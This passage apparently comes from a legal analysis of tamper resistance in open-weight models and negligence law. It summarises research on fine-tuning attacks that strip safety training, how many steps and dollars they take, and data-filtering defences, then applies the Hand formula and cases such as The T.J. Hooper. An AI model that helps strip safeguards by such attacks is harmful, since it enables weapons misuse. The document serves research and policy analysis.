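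In other runs, the attack damaged the model's general ability. With VAA protecting Qwen3-8B at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while the general score dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about what guessing yields on four-option questions. This left the attacker with a poor tool, even though VAA is an anchoring method and isn't designed to make the model collapse. CTRAP is designed to do so, but it had much less effect on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and the general score fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

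The study has several limits. Each run used a single seed, and the 72 runs cover only 24 defended models, each at three settings. All the attacks used one collection of harmful examples. The six defences did not include RepNoise, TAR or SEAM, and the study did not test the information-removal template. It may also overstate VAA's success on Zephyr, because the attacks stopped after three passes through the data and a longer attack might have worked.

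### The several-hundred-step estimate

Drawing on outside tests, Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences withstand only around several hundred training steps. This estimate covers methods designed specifically to resist tampering. The few that lasted longer usually caused serious damage to the model's general knowledge and fluency. Ordinary safety training and unlearning tend to fail within dozens of steps. The results from TamperBench and the 72 longer runs are broadly consistent with these findings.

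A lawyer should treat the number as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it pools tests of different models and different kinds of harm and comes with no batch size or price. It also applies only to defences that a developer adds after the original training. Within those limits it is hard to dispute, so a developer who relies on such a defence today should expect a competent attacker to defeat it.

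### Data filtering: the Deep Ignorance experiment

Every defence described so far starts with a model already trained on the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, removed the material from the training data instead. Their filter had to process hundreds of millions of documents with little compute, so they built it in two stages. First, they used a language model to extract a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses. Software then searched the training text for these terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two, which was about 92% of the total. The rest went to a small classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, to determine which to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained two or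 more of the terms.

The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model did. It ran on 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, which comes to roughly $7,900 at $2.74 per chip-hour. The larger drawback is that it also removed harmless text, because O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. They acknowledge that standard tests might miss some of the damage.

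The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice biology questions, which serve as a proxy for knowledge of weapons. On the original question set, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The attack consisted of two passes through the 24,453 documents, about 305 million tokens. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not revive the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

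Whether filtering only delays an attacker or seriously hinders one depends on what the attacker lacks. The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost $93 at the price of the somewhat older H100. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the likely figure at about $200. Judged by these costs, even the best available safeguard only delays the attack, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost.

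The researchers put more hope in data being hard to find, since an attacker has to supply what a filtered model never learned. The question set and the documents used in the attack belong to a larger collection that cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute. If this is right, filtering makes an attack more expensive in a way that no post-training defence does. But nobody yet knows how good the attacker's data would have to be.

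### Where filtering does not help

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use information supplied in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking blocked many of these answers, so the two methods complement each other unless an attacker both fine-tunes the model and supplies documents.

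How much this weakness matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues observe that if a search tool can find the information, a person can too, so the model adds little. But the model may still help by explaining and combining what it finds. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model ignorant of a subject would be worse at searching for information about it than a knowledgeable model, as human novices are compared with experts, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

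Filtering training data also seems to limit what a model knows but not what it is willing to do. Researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas being rude or complying with a criminal request requires no special knowledge. A rule requiring filtering would therefore work better against the misuse of weapons science than against harassment or fraud.

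### Larger models and stronger suppression

According to the forum post, nobody had rigorously studied how tamper resistance changes as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (late 2026) begins to do so for models that predict protein sequences much as a chatbot predicts words. The study removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at viral proteins but no worse at others. Larger models lost more of this ability, and it took more effort to restore. These results are encouraging for filtering, though protein models are very different from general assistants.

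Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, filters the training text and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, takes one step that deliberately makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. DETER raised this number to 3 times that of filtering alone in their smallest model, and the ratio rose to 20 in their largest, which had about one billion parameters. General performance hardly suffered, although the largest model did somewhat worse on biology, the subject closest to medicine, than it did with filtering alone.

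Although the ratio is large, the absolute numbers are small. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens with DETER and 0.10 million with filtering alone. Under the assumptions behind the $20 attack, one H100 would process the 2.09 million tokens for a model of that size in about 43 seconds. DETER greatly lengthened the attack, but the attack remained trivially cheap. The much larger figure in the Deep Ignorance experiment comes from a bigger model and a different measure of recovery, so the two results are not directly comparable. The evidence that DETER's advantage grows with model size is promising, but it comes from only four small models.

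Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter more precisely by removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of the document. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, token-level filtering gave roughly twice the resistance of ordinary filtering. Rathi and Radford admit that classifiers struggle with information that has both good and bad uses, but consider filtering the safer option while post-training safeguards remain weak. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) addresses attempts to teach a released model a forbidden skill from entirely new data. Tse and colleagues describe mathematical guarantees for safeguards as promising in concept but not yet demonstrated on the most advanced models.

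### Filtering by leading developers

Evidence from leading developers is scarcer and less encouraging than evidence from the laboratory. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's pre-release tests of gpt-oss, in which one form of filtering proved ineffective. They infer that success may depend on the details of the filter. Outsiders can seldom check, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what it had filtered or how it had judged the outcome. A developer's statement that it "filtered the training data" is therefore weak evidence of care unless it includes those details.

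Hacking may be harder to filter than biology. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and they give attacking and defending software as an example. If a filter leaves most of a dangerous skill in place, tamper resistance offers little protection, because anyone who downloads the model gets that skill without tampering.

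## Reasonable care in negligence: which precautions are worth their cost

Negligence law requires developers to take reasonable care, but not every precaution that would reduce a risk. Every known safeguard leaves some risk that an attacker will overcome it, but that alone does not excuse a developer from taking reasonable care. An influential way to decide what care is reasonable is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent.

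### The Hand formula

The comparison comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about an accident in New York harbour. In January 1944 a tug crew retied the lines of the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour for the United States government. The barge broke loose, hit another vessel and sank. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, was not on board. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. He reasoned that this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if B was less than P × L. Hand thought that in this case the owner should have kept a bargee aboard during working hours.

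This version treats the precaution as if it would remove the risk completely, which few precautions do. The marginal version counts only the improvement. If P₀ is the probability of harm without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it, reasonable care requires the precaution when

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

The right-hand side is the expected harm that the precaution prevents.

Juries do not usually see this formula. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is more useful to lawyers, who can use it to identify the facts the two sides need to argue about.

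### The untaken precaution

A claimant has to name a precaution the developer should have taken but did not. Otherwise, a court cannot weigh the burden of the precaution against the reduction in risk. In Hand's case, the precaution was keeping a bargee aboard. "The model should have been more tamper-resistant" would not be enough, because it describes a result. The claimant would have to say how the developer could have achieved it, at what cost, and how much safer the public would have been.

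For an open-weight model there are four main candidates:

- The developer could have added a defence to the finished model. This is fairly cheap, but if an attacker can train through the defence for a few dollars, it hardly changes the probability of harm.
- It could have filtered the training data, which works best against the misuse of specialised science.
- It could have staged access, for example by letting selected organisations use the model before everyone else. If the danger is hacking, the people who run important computer systems can use that time to find and repair weaknesses. A delay is worth less against a biological weapon, for which there may be nothing to repair.
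- It could have withheld the weights and offered the model only through an API. This prevents people from retraining the model on their own machines, but gives up the benefits of open release.

The burden of filtering depends heavily on when the developer could have acted, because filtering is cheap before training and very expensive afterwards. A claimant would therefore argue that the developer was careless before training began. The developer could reply that nobody knew at that stage how dangerous the model would be. This reply is weak if the developer was trying to match closed models whose makers had already published warnings about biological weapons.

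### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that someone could misuse to cause a disaster. Without precautions, the probability of the disaster is 0.4%. The table shows how much expected harm each precaution prevents for a disaster costing $1 billion and for one costing $100 billion. All the figures are invented.

| Precaution | Probability that remains | Harm prevented if L is $1 billion | Harm prevented if L is $100 billion |
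|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defence | 0.38% | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Filtering | 0.1% | $3 million | $300 million |
| Withholding the weights | 0% | $4 million | $400 million |

For the smaller disaster, the weak defence reduces expected harm by (0.4% − 0.38%) × $1 billion = $200,000. Reasonable care requires it only if it costs less than that, including any damage to the model's usefulness. By the same calculation, the developer should filter if filtering costs less than $3 million. Withholding the weights would prevent $4 million of expected harm but deprive the public of $10 million of benefits, so the developer may release the model.

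Now suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion, and the developer has already filtered the data. A 0.1% risk remains, so withholding the weights would prevent a further 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million of expected harm. The benefits of release are still $10 million, so reasonable care now requires the developer to withhold the weights, even though the filter works as well as before.

Withholding a model becomes necessary when the possible loss reaches the value of the benefits divided by the remaining probability of that loss. With no precautions, this threshold is $10 million ÷ 0.4% = $2.5 billion. The weak defence raises it only to about $2.6 billion, while filtering raises it to $10 billion, so a good safeguard can justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. But filtering raises the threshold only fourfold, whereas the possible harm from a misused model ranges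 from one stolen bank balance to a pandemic. The standard of care therefore depends more on the harm at stake than on the defence. A defence that lasts 500 training steps could be ample for a model whose worst likely misuse is spam, but far too weak for one that could help someone make a virus.

The example is simpler than a real case in at least two ways. It keeps the benefits at $10 million while making the disaster a hundred times worse, but a more dangerous model is often more capable and therefore more useful. If its benefits were worth $150 million, the developer could release the filtered model even at the higher loss. The example also assumes that withholding the weights eliminates all the benefits. If customers using an API and a few trusted researchers could still get $6 million of those benefits, the burden of withholding would fall to $4 million. The threshold for the filtered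 model would then be $4 billion, leaving aside any risk from the API and the researchers.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale Law School professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis on which tort law governs the release of advanced models, though many legal scholars think it is the wrong tool for AI. He also co-wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer that explains existing law to developers and policymakers.

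Part of his argument is that negligence covers developers whether or not they have a commercial motive. Products liability, the special body of law on defective goods, covers sales and other commercial distribution. It might apply to a company that gives away weights to increase demand for its paid services, but almost certainly not to a developer with no commercial motive. As an article on the legal site Lawfare explains, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty extends to how it develops, stores and releases its models.

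Ramakrishnan also values negligence because it lets a court count benefits to other people. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, however careful it had been, it would have a reason to make the model a worse teacher for everyone. Under negligence, the court can ask whether offering the lessons was reasonable given their value to honest students.

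For tamper resistance, the most important part of the article concerns developers who had no effective safeguard available. Gabriel Weil, who makes the case for strict liability (liability without fault) in *Your AI Breaks It?*, has argued elsewhere that negligence cannot deal with this situation. In his view, negligence covers only failures to take precautions within an activity, so a court cannot fault a developer if no precaution would have worked. Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to release can itself be careless. If Ramakrishnan is right, a developer who proves that every known defence fails would still have to show that an open release was reasonable. He even expects that a developer who argued that it could not reduce the risk would risk punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

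A claimant has some authority for arguing that the developer should have withheld the weights, though it is weaker than a claimant would like. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania accepted that a drug company can be negligent in selling a drug at all, but it had in mind drugs too harmful for anyone to use, and most people who download an open-weight model use it harmlessly. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a passer-by hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot do so without substantial risk, but the cricket club won because balls rarely left the ground. American judges can also dismiss such a claim by ruling that the developer owed no duty, if they think it raises policy questions too broad for a jury. A claimant would therefore be wise to argue, as an alternative, that the developer should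 at least have filtered the training data.

Ramakrishnan rejects the view that developers should bear no liability when other people misuse or modify their models, but he does not say how much they should bear. He accepts that judges may need to dismiss many such claims early so that fear of lawsuits does not keep useful models off the market. His article supports weighing the costs and benefits of release, but it does not specify how much tamper resistance that weighing should require.

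### The benefits of openness as part of the burden

The benefits valued at $10 million in the worked example are hard to price. According to Ramakrishnan, open release lets independent researchers study how a model works internally, which they generally cannot do through an API. It also lets smaller companies compete with the few that train the largest models, and wide use of American models may give the United States more influence over global standards. But he also notes that hostile governments can use the weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) adds that when many companies can host the same model, competition pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. Little of this value reaches the developer, so a court that counted only the developer's lost profit would understate the burden of withholding the weights.

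The technology industry made the public case for these benefits in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. It followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and reports that the Trump administration might restrict Chinese models. The letter asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models", in words that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) quotes. Its main arguments were that:

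- open weights help start-ups, universities and research laboratories most, because these groups can adapt a model without building one;
- relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, since attackers can break into them and users can misuse them;
- open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers.

Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, initially signed the letter. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined within days, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories.

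Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a published statement on 27 July. He denied ever wanting a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that openness widens access, strengthens competition and gives customers more control. But he disputed the letter's claims about safety, and thought it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to build and help attackers more than defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence could take years. He wanted the government to require safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and to use the results to settle the question.

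Both sides had money at stake. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Anthropic sells closed models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported accusations, including from White House adviser David Sacks, that the company was using safety concerns to protect its business. A court could reasonably give little weight to either side's general claims and ask for evidence about the particular model.

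That evidence may differ from one danger to another. An open model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them, so some of its dangerous ability also counts as a benefit. Ramakrishnan cites a US government agency's view that publishing security tools has generally done more good than harm, though he considers AI's effect on the balance between attack and defence unsettled. The defensive benefit is harder to see in biology, at least for Amodei's example of a weaponised virus.

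The benefits in the letter also bear mainly on whether to publish the weights at all. A model trained on filtered data still gives start-ups a cheap base to build on and researchers something to study. A developer can therefore cite these benefits against a claim that it should have withheld the weights, but they are a much weaker defense for publishing a model trained on unfiltered text about biological weapons.

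### Unknown probabilities

The probability of harm is the hardest number to find. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past journeys, but Ramakrishnan notes that there is no public record of anyone carrying out a biological attack with a model's help. Tamper tests can show that an attacker needs 300 steps to remove a safeguard, but not how many people want to remove it or how many of those could turn the model's advice into a weapon.

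A court can sometimes decide without a precise estimate of how much a precaution reduces the risk, by calculating the smallest reduction that would justify its cost. If withholding the weights costs $10 million and the disaster would cost $100 billion, withholding is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than $10 million ÷ $100 billion, or 1 in 10,000. Two experts who put the reduction at 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000 disagree by a factor of ten, but both estimates favor withholding. The method fails when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they may well for an event that has never happened. The court would then have to decide which expert to believe without help from the formula.

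Liability may also discourage developers from gathering the evidence. A test showing that a defence fails after 300 steps helps the developer choose a better precaution, but it also gives a future claimant proof that the developer knew of the weakness, which can support punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in using tort law to govern AI, and one that a different liability rule would not fix. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 American experts to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measure, and they rated rewards for finding and disclosing risks as one of the two most promising. If they are right, liability may discourage some of the most useful work.

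The problem should be less severe for tamper resistance than for many other risks. A claimant who says a developer failed to test its model normally has to show what the test would have revealed, which is difficult if the developer controls the model. With open weights, an expert can download the released version and run the missing test years later. Choosing not to test therefore gives the developer less protection, and a judge might see it as carelessness in itself because tests of smaller models are cheap. However, a later test cannot prove what the developer knew at the time of release.

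### Losses too large to pay

A court cannot collect more than a company owns, so the company has less reason to prevent losses larger than its assets. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, because a developer can escape liability altogether by taking enough care. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three levels of safety, and a possible disaster would cost $200 billion. The first three columns of the table use his figures, and the last two follow from them.

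| Safety measures | Cost | Probability of disaster | Expected loss if found negligent | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

The expected loss is the probability of disaster multiplied by the $5 billion the developer could lose. If a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million for them and faces no liability. That is cheaper than the $60 million total for the basic measures, so the developer has a financial reason under negligence law to choose the safer option.

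The Hand formula, however, requires the comprehensive measures, which cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent a further 0.4% × $200 billion = $800 million of expected harm. If the court insisted on them, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability. A developer that cared only about money would instead take the basic measures and accept a 1% chance of bankruptcy, for a total expected cost of $60 million. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both stronger levels, but on his own figures the incentive is too weak to make the comprehensive level worthwhile for the developer. The rule works best when the required precaution is cheap compared with what the company could lose, and a catastrophic risk may require much more expensive precautions. He does conclude that liability alone cannot ensure enough care against losses that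 would bankrupt a developer.

Insurance could help if insurers were willing to cover the risk, but Ramakrishnan doubts that they easily could, because a developer can hardly foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the Supreme Court of California refused to hold makers of non-defective components liable for dangers in products that included them, partly because it doubted that the makers could insure against unknowable hazards. An open-weight developer could make the same argument about models that others have altered. But a claimant would answer that researchers have documented the removal of safeguards for years, so at least that hazard is known.

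In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now says such capabilities are emerging and governments urgently need to regulate developers before harm occurs. He would keep negligence liability as a backstop, because regulators may lack expertise or come under the influence of the companies they oversee.

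### Harm that would have happened anyway

The argument that an attacker would have used another model anyway bears on reasonable care as well as on causation. In the invented example with the $100 billion disaster, a rival might already have released an equally dangerous model without a filter. The probability of the disaster would then be 0.395% if the developer withholds its model and 0.4% if it publishes. Withholding would prevent only 0.005% × $100 billion = $5 million of expected harm, which is less than the $10 million of benefits of publishing. Filtering the developer's model would also prevent at most $5 million of expected harm, although it was worth $300 million when there was no rival.

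This argument becomes stronger as capable models spread. Ramakrishnan cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open models would match the hacking ability of his company's newest model within a year and a half. Ramakrishnan suggests that once attackers have such models, releasing another may be reasonable because defenders need them too.

The argument should not help the developer of the most capable open-weight model, because no equally capable open model exists at release. Pointing to an equally capable closed model is only a partial answer, since its operator can still block abusers. Even where a comparable open model exists, the developer would need to show that an attacker could obtain, run and modify it about as easily.

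If two developers release similar models in the same month, each can make the circular argument that the other's release made its own harmless. A court that judged them separately might excuse both, even if the public would have been much safer if neither had released its model. A regulator could avoid this by applying the same requirement to both before either release.

Causation is also harder to prove when other models are available, because the developer of an open-weight model has no record showing that the attacker used it. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to choose open-weight release, the riskier option, though under negligence they must weigh that incentive against the risk that a court will find the choice careless.

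He expects courts to relax the rules of proof when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. This could help a victim who can identify the model but cannot prove that a filter would have stopped the attack. It would not help a victim who cannot say whose model the attacker used. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California addressed a similar gap by letting a person harmed by a drug recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Those manufacturers had all made the same drug, whereas open-weight models differ in the knowledge they contain and how easily people can alter them, and a model's share of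 downloads is a poor measure of its share of the harm.

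## How negligence law treats new and unreliable technology

Under the Hand formula, whether reasonable care requires a device can change over time. As a technology matures, it usually becomes cheaper and fails less often, so the burden of using it falls and the harm it prevents rises. Suppose accidents cost a business $100,000 a year, and a new device costs $60,000 a year but prevents only three accidents in ten. It prevents $30,000 in annual losses, so reasonable care does not require it. If a later version costs $20,000 a year and prevents eight accidents in ten, it prevents $80,000 in annual losses, and a business that does not use it is negligent. Industries have often argued that their own customs should determine when a device has become necessary.

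### Tugs without radios

The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an opinion by Learned Hand. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were heading north from Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on the way to New York, in fair weather. A gale caught them near Atlantic City the next day. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both barges sank on 10 March.

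The government broadcast weather forecasts from Arlington twice a day. Four other tugs with similar tows had set out at the same time and taken shelter at the breakwater on 8 March. Three of their captains testified, and the trial judge concluded that the radio forecasts had persuaded them to stop. The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios of their own, one of them home-made, but neither worked properly. One captain said he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecasts, and the other said he quite likely would have. The tugs' owner argued that it had no duty to supply radios.

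In the trial of *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, Judge Coxe held that the standard for a vessel's equipment changes as knowledge and experience grow. But he also relied on custom. A captain had testified that 90% of coastal tugs carried efficient radio sets, which Coxe considered almost a universal practice.

Hand reached the same result on appeal but rejected the finding of a general custom, because only one towing company supplied its tugs with radio sets and the others left crews to supply their own. He held that the lack of a general custom did not excuse the tug owner. A trade's ordinary practice is usually careful enough, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts ultimately decide how much care is required. Hand noted that a suitable set cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave the barges great protection.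 The tug owner had to pay only half of the barges' loss because the barges had also been unfit for the voyage.

Hand also wrote that some precautions are so necessary that even an entire industry's neglect of them is no excuse. He did not need to go that far to decide the case, since some tugs did carry radios and the court could side with the more careful owners. The case also concerned seaworthiness, a vessel's fitness for its voyage, rather than ordinary negligence, but American courts cite it well beyond shipping. A federal court in Wisconsin cited it in 2023, in a case against the machinery maker Caterpillar, observing that industry norms may fall short of reasonable care.

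An AI developer therefore cannot win just by showing that its competitors skip the same precaution. But a claimant who points to a new device needs evidence that it is affordable and works, as Hand had for the radio.

### The equivalent of the radio

The table compares the tug radio with the two main ways of making a model resist tampering.

| | Tug radio in 1928 | Defence added after training | Data filtering |
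|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | On sale, and already on many tugs | Published methods, tested mostly on small models | Possible only before training |
| Reliability | Good, with maintenance | Usually fails within several hundred steps of fine-tuning | Lasted up to 10,000 steps in one study, but failed when attackers also supplied documents |
| Cost | Small | Some methods take away much of the model's ability | Under 1% of the computing for training in that study, plus some lost harmless text |
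| Proof of benefit | Captains who heard the forecast took shelter | Mostly the inventors' own tests, which outsiders have often failed to confirm | Controlled experiments, with harmless substitutes for weapons knowledge |

Defences added after training fall short mainly because they are unreliable. To be as reliable as the radio, such a defence would have to survive outside tests with a realistic attack budget, on a model of the size the developer is releasing, without ruining the model. No published defence has done this.

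Filtering training data comes closer, at least for biology. Several leading companies say they do it, so a claimant could use Hand's reasoning that those who thought a device necessary were right and the others were too slack. The developer could answer that the best evidence comes from models far smaller than its own, and that OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective. A court would have to decide whether evidence from small models is good enough. The claimant probably has the better argument, because filtering costs little and the possible harm is enormous, so even a small reduction in the probability of disaster can justify it despite imperfect evidence.

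A tamper test may be closer to the radio than any safeguard is. A radio would have given the tug captains information that led them to stop, and a developer can learn from a tamper test how easily someone could strip the safeguards. For smaller models, the test is cheap to run. It is very good at exposing a weak safeguard, which is what a developer most needs to know before an irreversible release, though it can't prove that a safeguard is sound. A duty to test is therefore easier to justify today than a duty to include a particular safeguard. The claimant would still have to show that a careful developer who had seen the result would have acted differently, as the tug captains admitted they would have done.

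### The argument that nobody can require an unreliable precaution

Developers can argue from the failure of current defences to the conclusion that the law should not demand them:

1. Reasonable care requires a precaution only if it prevents more expected harm than it costs.
2. A competent attacker can cheaply remove any defence that a developer adds to a finished model.
3. A defence that an attacker can cheaply remove prevents almost no harm.
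4. Adding the defence costs the developer something.
5. Reasonable care therefore does not require the defence.

The first premise restates the Hand formula. Outside tests support the second premise for models of moderate size, but the largest models are harder to retrain, and testers have published much less about them. The fourth premise is true, but the cost may be tiny.

The third premise is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that everybody will do what a competent attacker can do. Suppose misuse of a model would cause $10 million of expected harm, and people whom the defence would stop account for a tenth of it. If the defence costs $200,000, reasonable care requires it, because it prevents $1 million of expected harm, even though the other $9 million remains.

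However, attackers look for weak defences, whereas storms occur whether or not a tug's radio works. A radio that breaks down on one voyage in ten therefore still helps on the other nine. But an attacker who defeats a model's defence can post the altered model for everyone else, and the tenth of the harm that the defence prevented might then fall to almost nothing. The third premise is therefore roughly right about determined attackers and the people who download their work, but wrong about accidental damage, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence. In the TamperBench tests, one defence that barely hindered malicious training still reduced the harm from benign fine-tuning.

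Even when the argument succeeds, it excuses the developer only for omitting that one defence. The developer may still have been careless in not filtering the data or in publishing the weights.

### When careful conduct means stopping

Ramakrishnan responds to the problem of useless safeguards by arguing that the decision to release a model can itself be careless. *The T.J. Hooper* offers some support, since the careful course in that case was to stop at the breakwater. Hand thought that a captain should not expose his tow to every gale that sound barges would probably survive. By analogy, a developer who knows its safeguards are weak should not publish a very dangerous model merely because a disaster is unlikely.

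But the tugs would have lost only a little time by waiting for the storm to pass. Nobody knows when, or whether, a reliable tamper defence will arrive, so a developer who has to wait for one might wait for ever. If reasonable care always required a reliable safeguard, negligence law would in effect ban open-weight release, even of models that could do little harm. The argument for waiting works only for a model whose remaining danger outweighs the benefits of openness, and the claimant would have to prove that about the model in question.

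Coxe's opinion also shows that much depends on what the developer knew. He blamed the owner for not giving the captains a way to get forecasts, but he did not blame the captains for sailing on in fair weather without a forecast. A developer that goes ahead after seeing its safeguards collapse in a test is in a worse position than the captains were, because it has been warned.

### A duty to invent something better

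A claimant might also argue that the developer should have spent more on research and found a defence that works. The Supreme Court of California made such claims much harder in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026). The drug company Gilead sold an HIV medicine called TDF, which can harm the kidneys and bones. It had begun testing a related drug, TAF, but stopped in 2004 and resumed only in 2010. TAF reached the market in 2015. Patients who had taken TDF sued, alleging that Gilead knew TAF was safer and held it back to make more money from TDF's patent.

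The patients accepted that TDF was not defective, so they needed the court to recognise a duty to bring out the safer drug sooner. The majority refused. When Gilead stopped developing TAF, it had compared the two drugs in a two-week trial of 30 people, only 20 of whom took TAF. Justice Groban wrote that a company cannot know at that stage whether a new drug is safer, because early trials are small and short and can miss rare or long-term side effects. He considered the link between the delay and the patients' injuries too remote, since a drug may fail later trials or the regulator may reject it, and fewer than one in eight drugs that enter human trials win approval. He also feared that the duty would push companies towards small improvements in existing drugs and away from diseases with no treatment. Justice Evans dissented and would have let a jury decide what Gilead knew.

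The ruling covers drugs, but much of its reasoning would help an AI developer accused of neglecting research, because a court is poorly placed to say how much a company should have spent on an idea that might have failed. The reasoning is less helpful to a developer accused of ignoring a method that others had already published and tested. Developers can use a data filter without a regulator's approval, whereas Gilead could not have sold TAF without years of further trials. Gilead's patients also conceded that the drug they took was not defective, a concession that a claimant who says an open-weight release was itself too dangerous does not make.

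### Knowledge at the time of release

Courts judge whether harm was foreseeable by what the defendant could have known when it acted. Groban warned that almost any harm looks foreseeable afterwards. If researchers publish a tamper defence in 2028, a claimant cannot use it to prove that a developer was careless in 2026.

Judges can fall into hindsight as easily as jurors. Hand wrote in 1932 that a good radio "can now be got at small cost", although the barges had sunk in 1928. Coxe was more careful about the date and found that radio was already in wide use by March 1928. The best protection against hindsight in the case was the other captains' decision to shelter before anyone knew how bad the storm would be. A court judging an AI release could look for similar evidence, such as a competitor's decision to keep a comparable model's weights private after testing it in the same month.

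The hindsight argument also has limits. A developer may have been unable to foresee the particular attack that defeated its defence, such as a training method invented six months later. But it could easily foresee that some attack would succeed, because outsiders had beaten most earlier defences. Since it knew it could not recall the weights, it should have considered attacks over the whole period in which people would use the model, not only those known at release.

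Sellers of ordinary products can have legal duties that continue after the sale. Courts in many American states require a seller to warn about a serious danger it discovers later, if it can identify and reach the people at risk and they can act on the warning. For example, a carmaker can write to registered owners about faulty brakes, and most owners will want them fixed. Courts are less willing to require a recall or repair unless a regulator has ordered one.

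These duties do little to prevent deliberate tampering with an open-weight model. The developer rarely knows who has a copy, and someone who wants to remove the safeguards will not install a stronger version. The eventual victims have no copy to repair. A public warning that describes the weakness may even help attackers find it. Warnings and new versions are still useful to companies that run the model for honest customers, and a developer could reasonably be required to provide them. But for the gravest risks, protection depends almost entirely on the care taken before release, because the developer should not count on being able to correct a mistake afterwards.

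### Custom and the incentive to innovate

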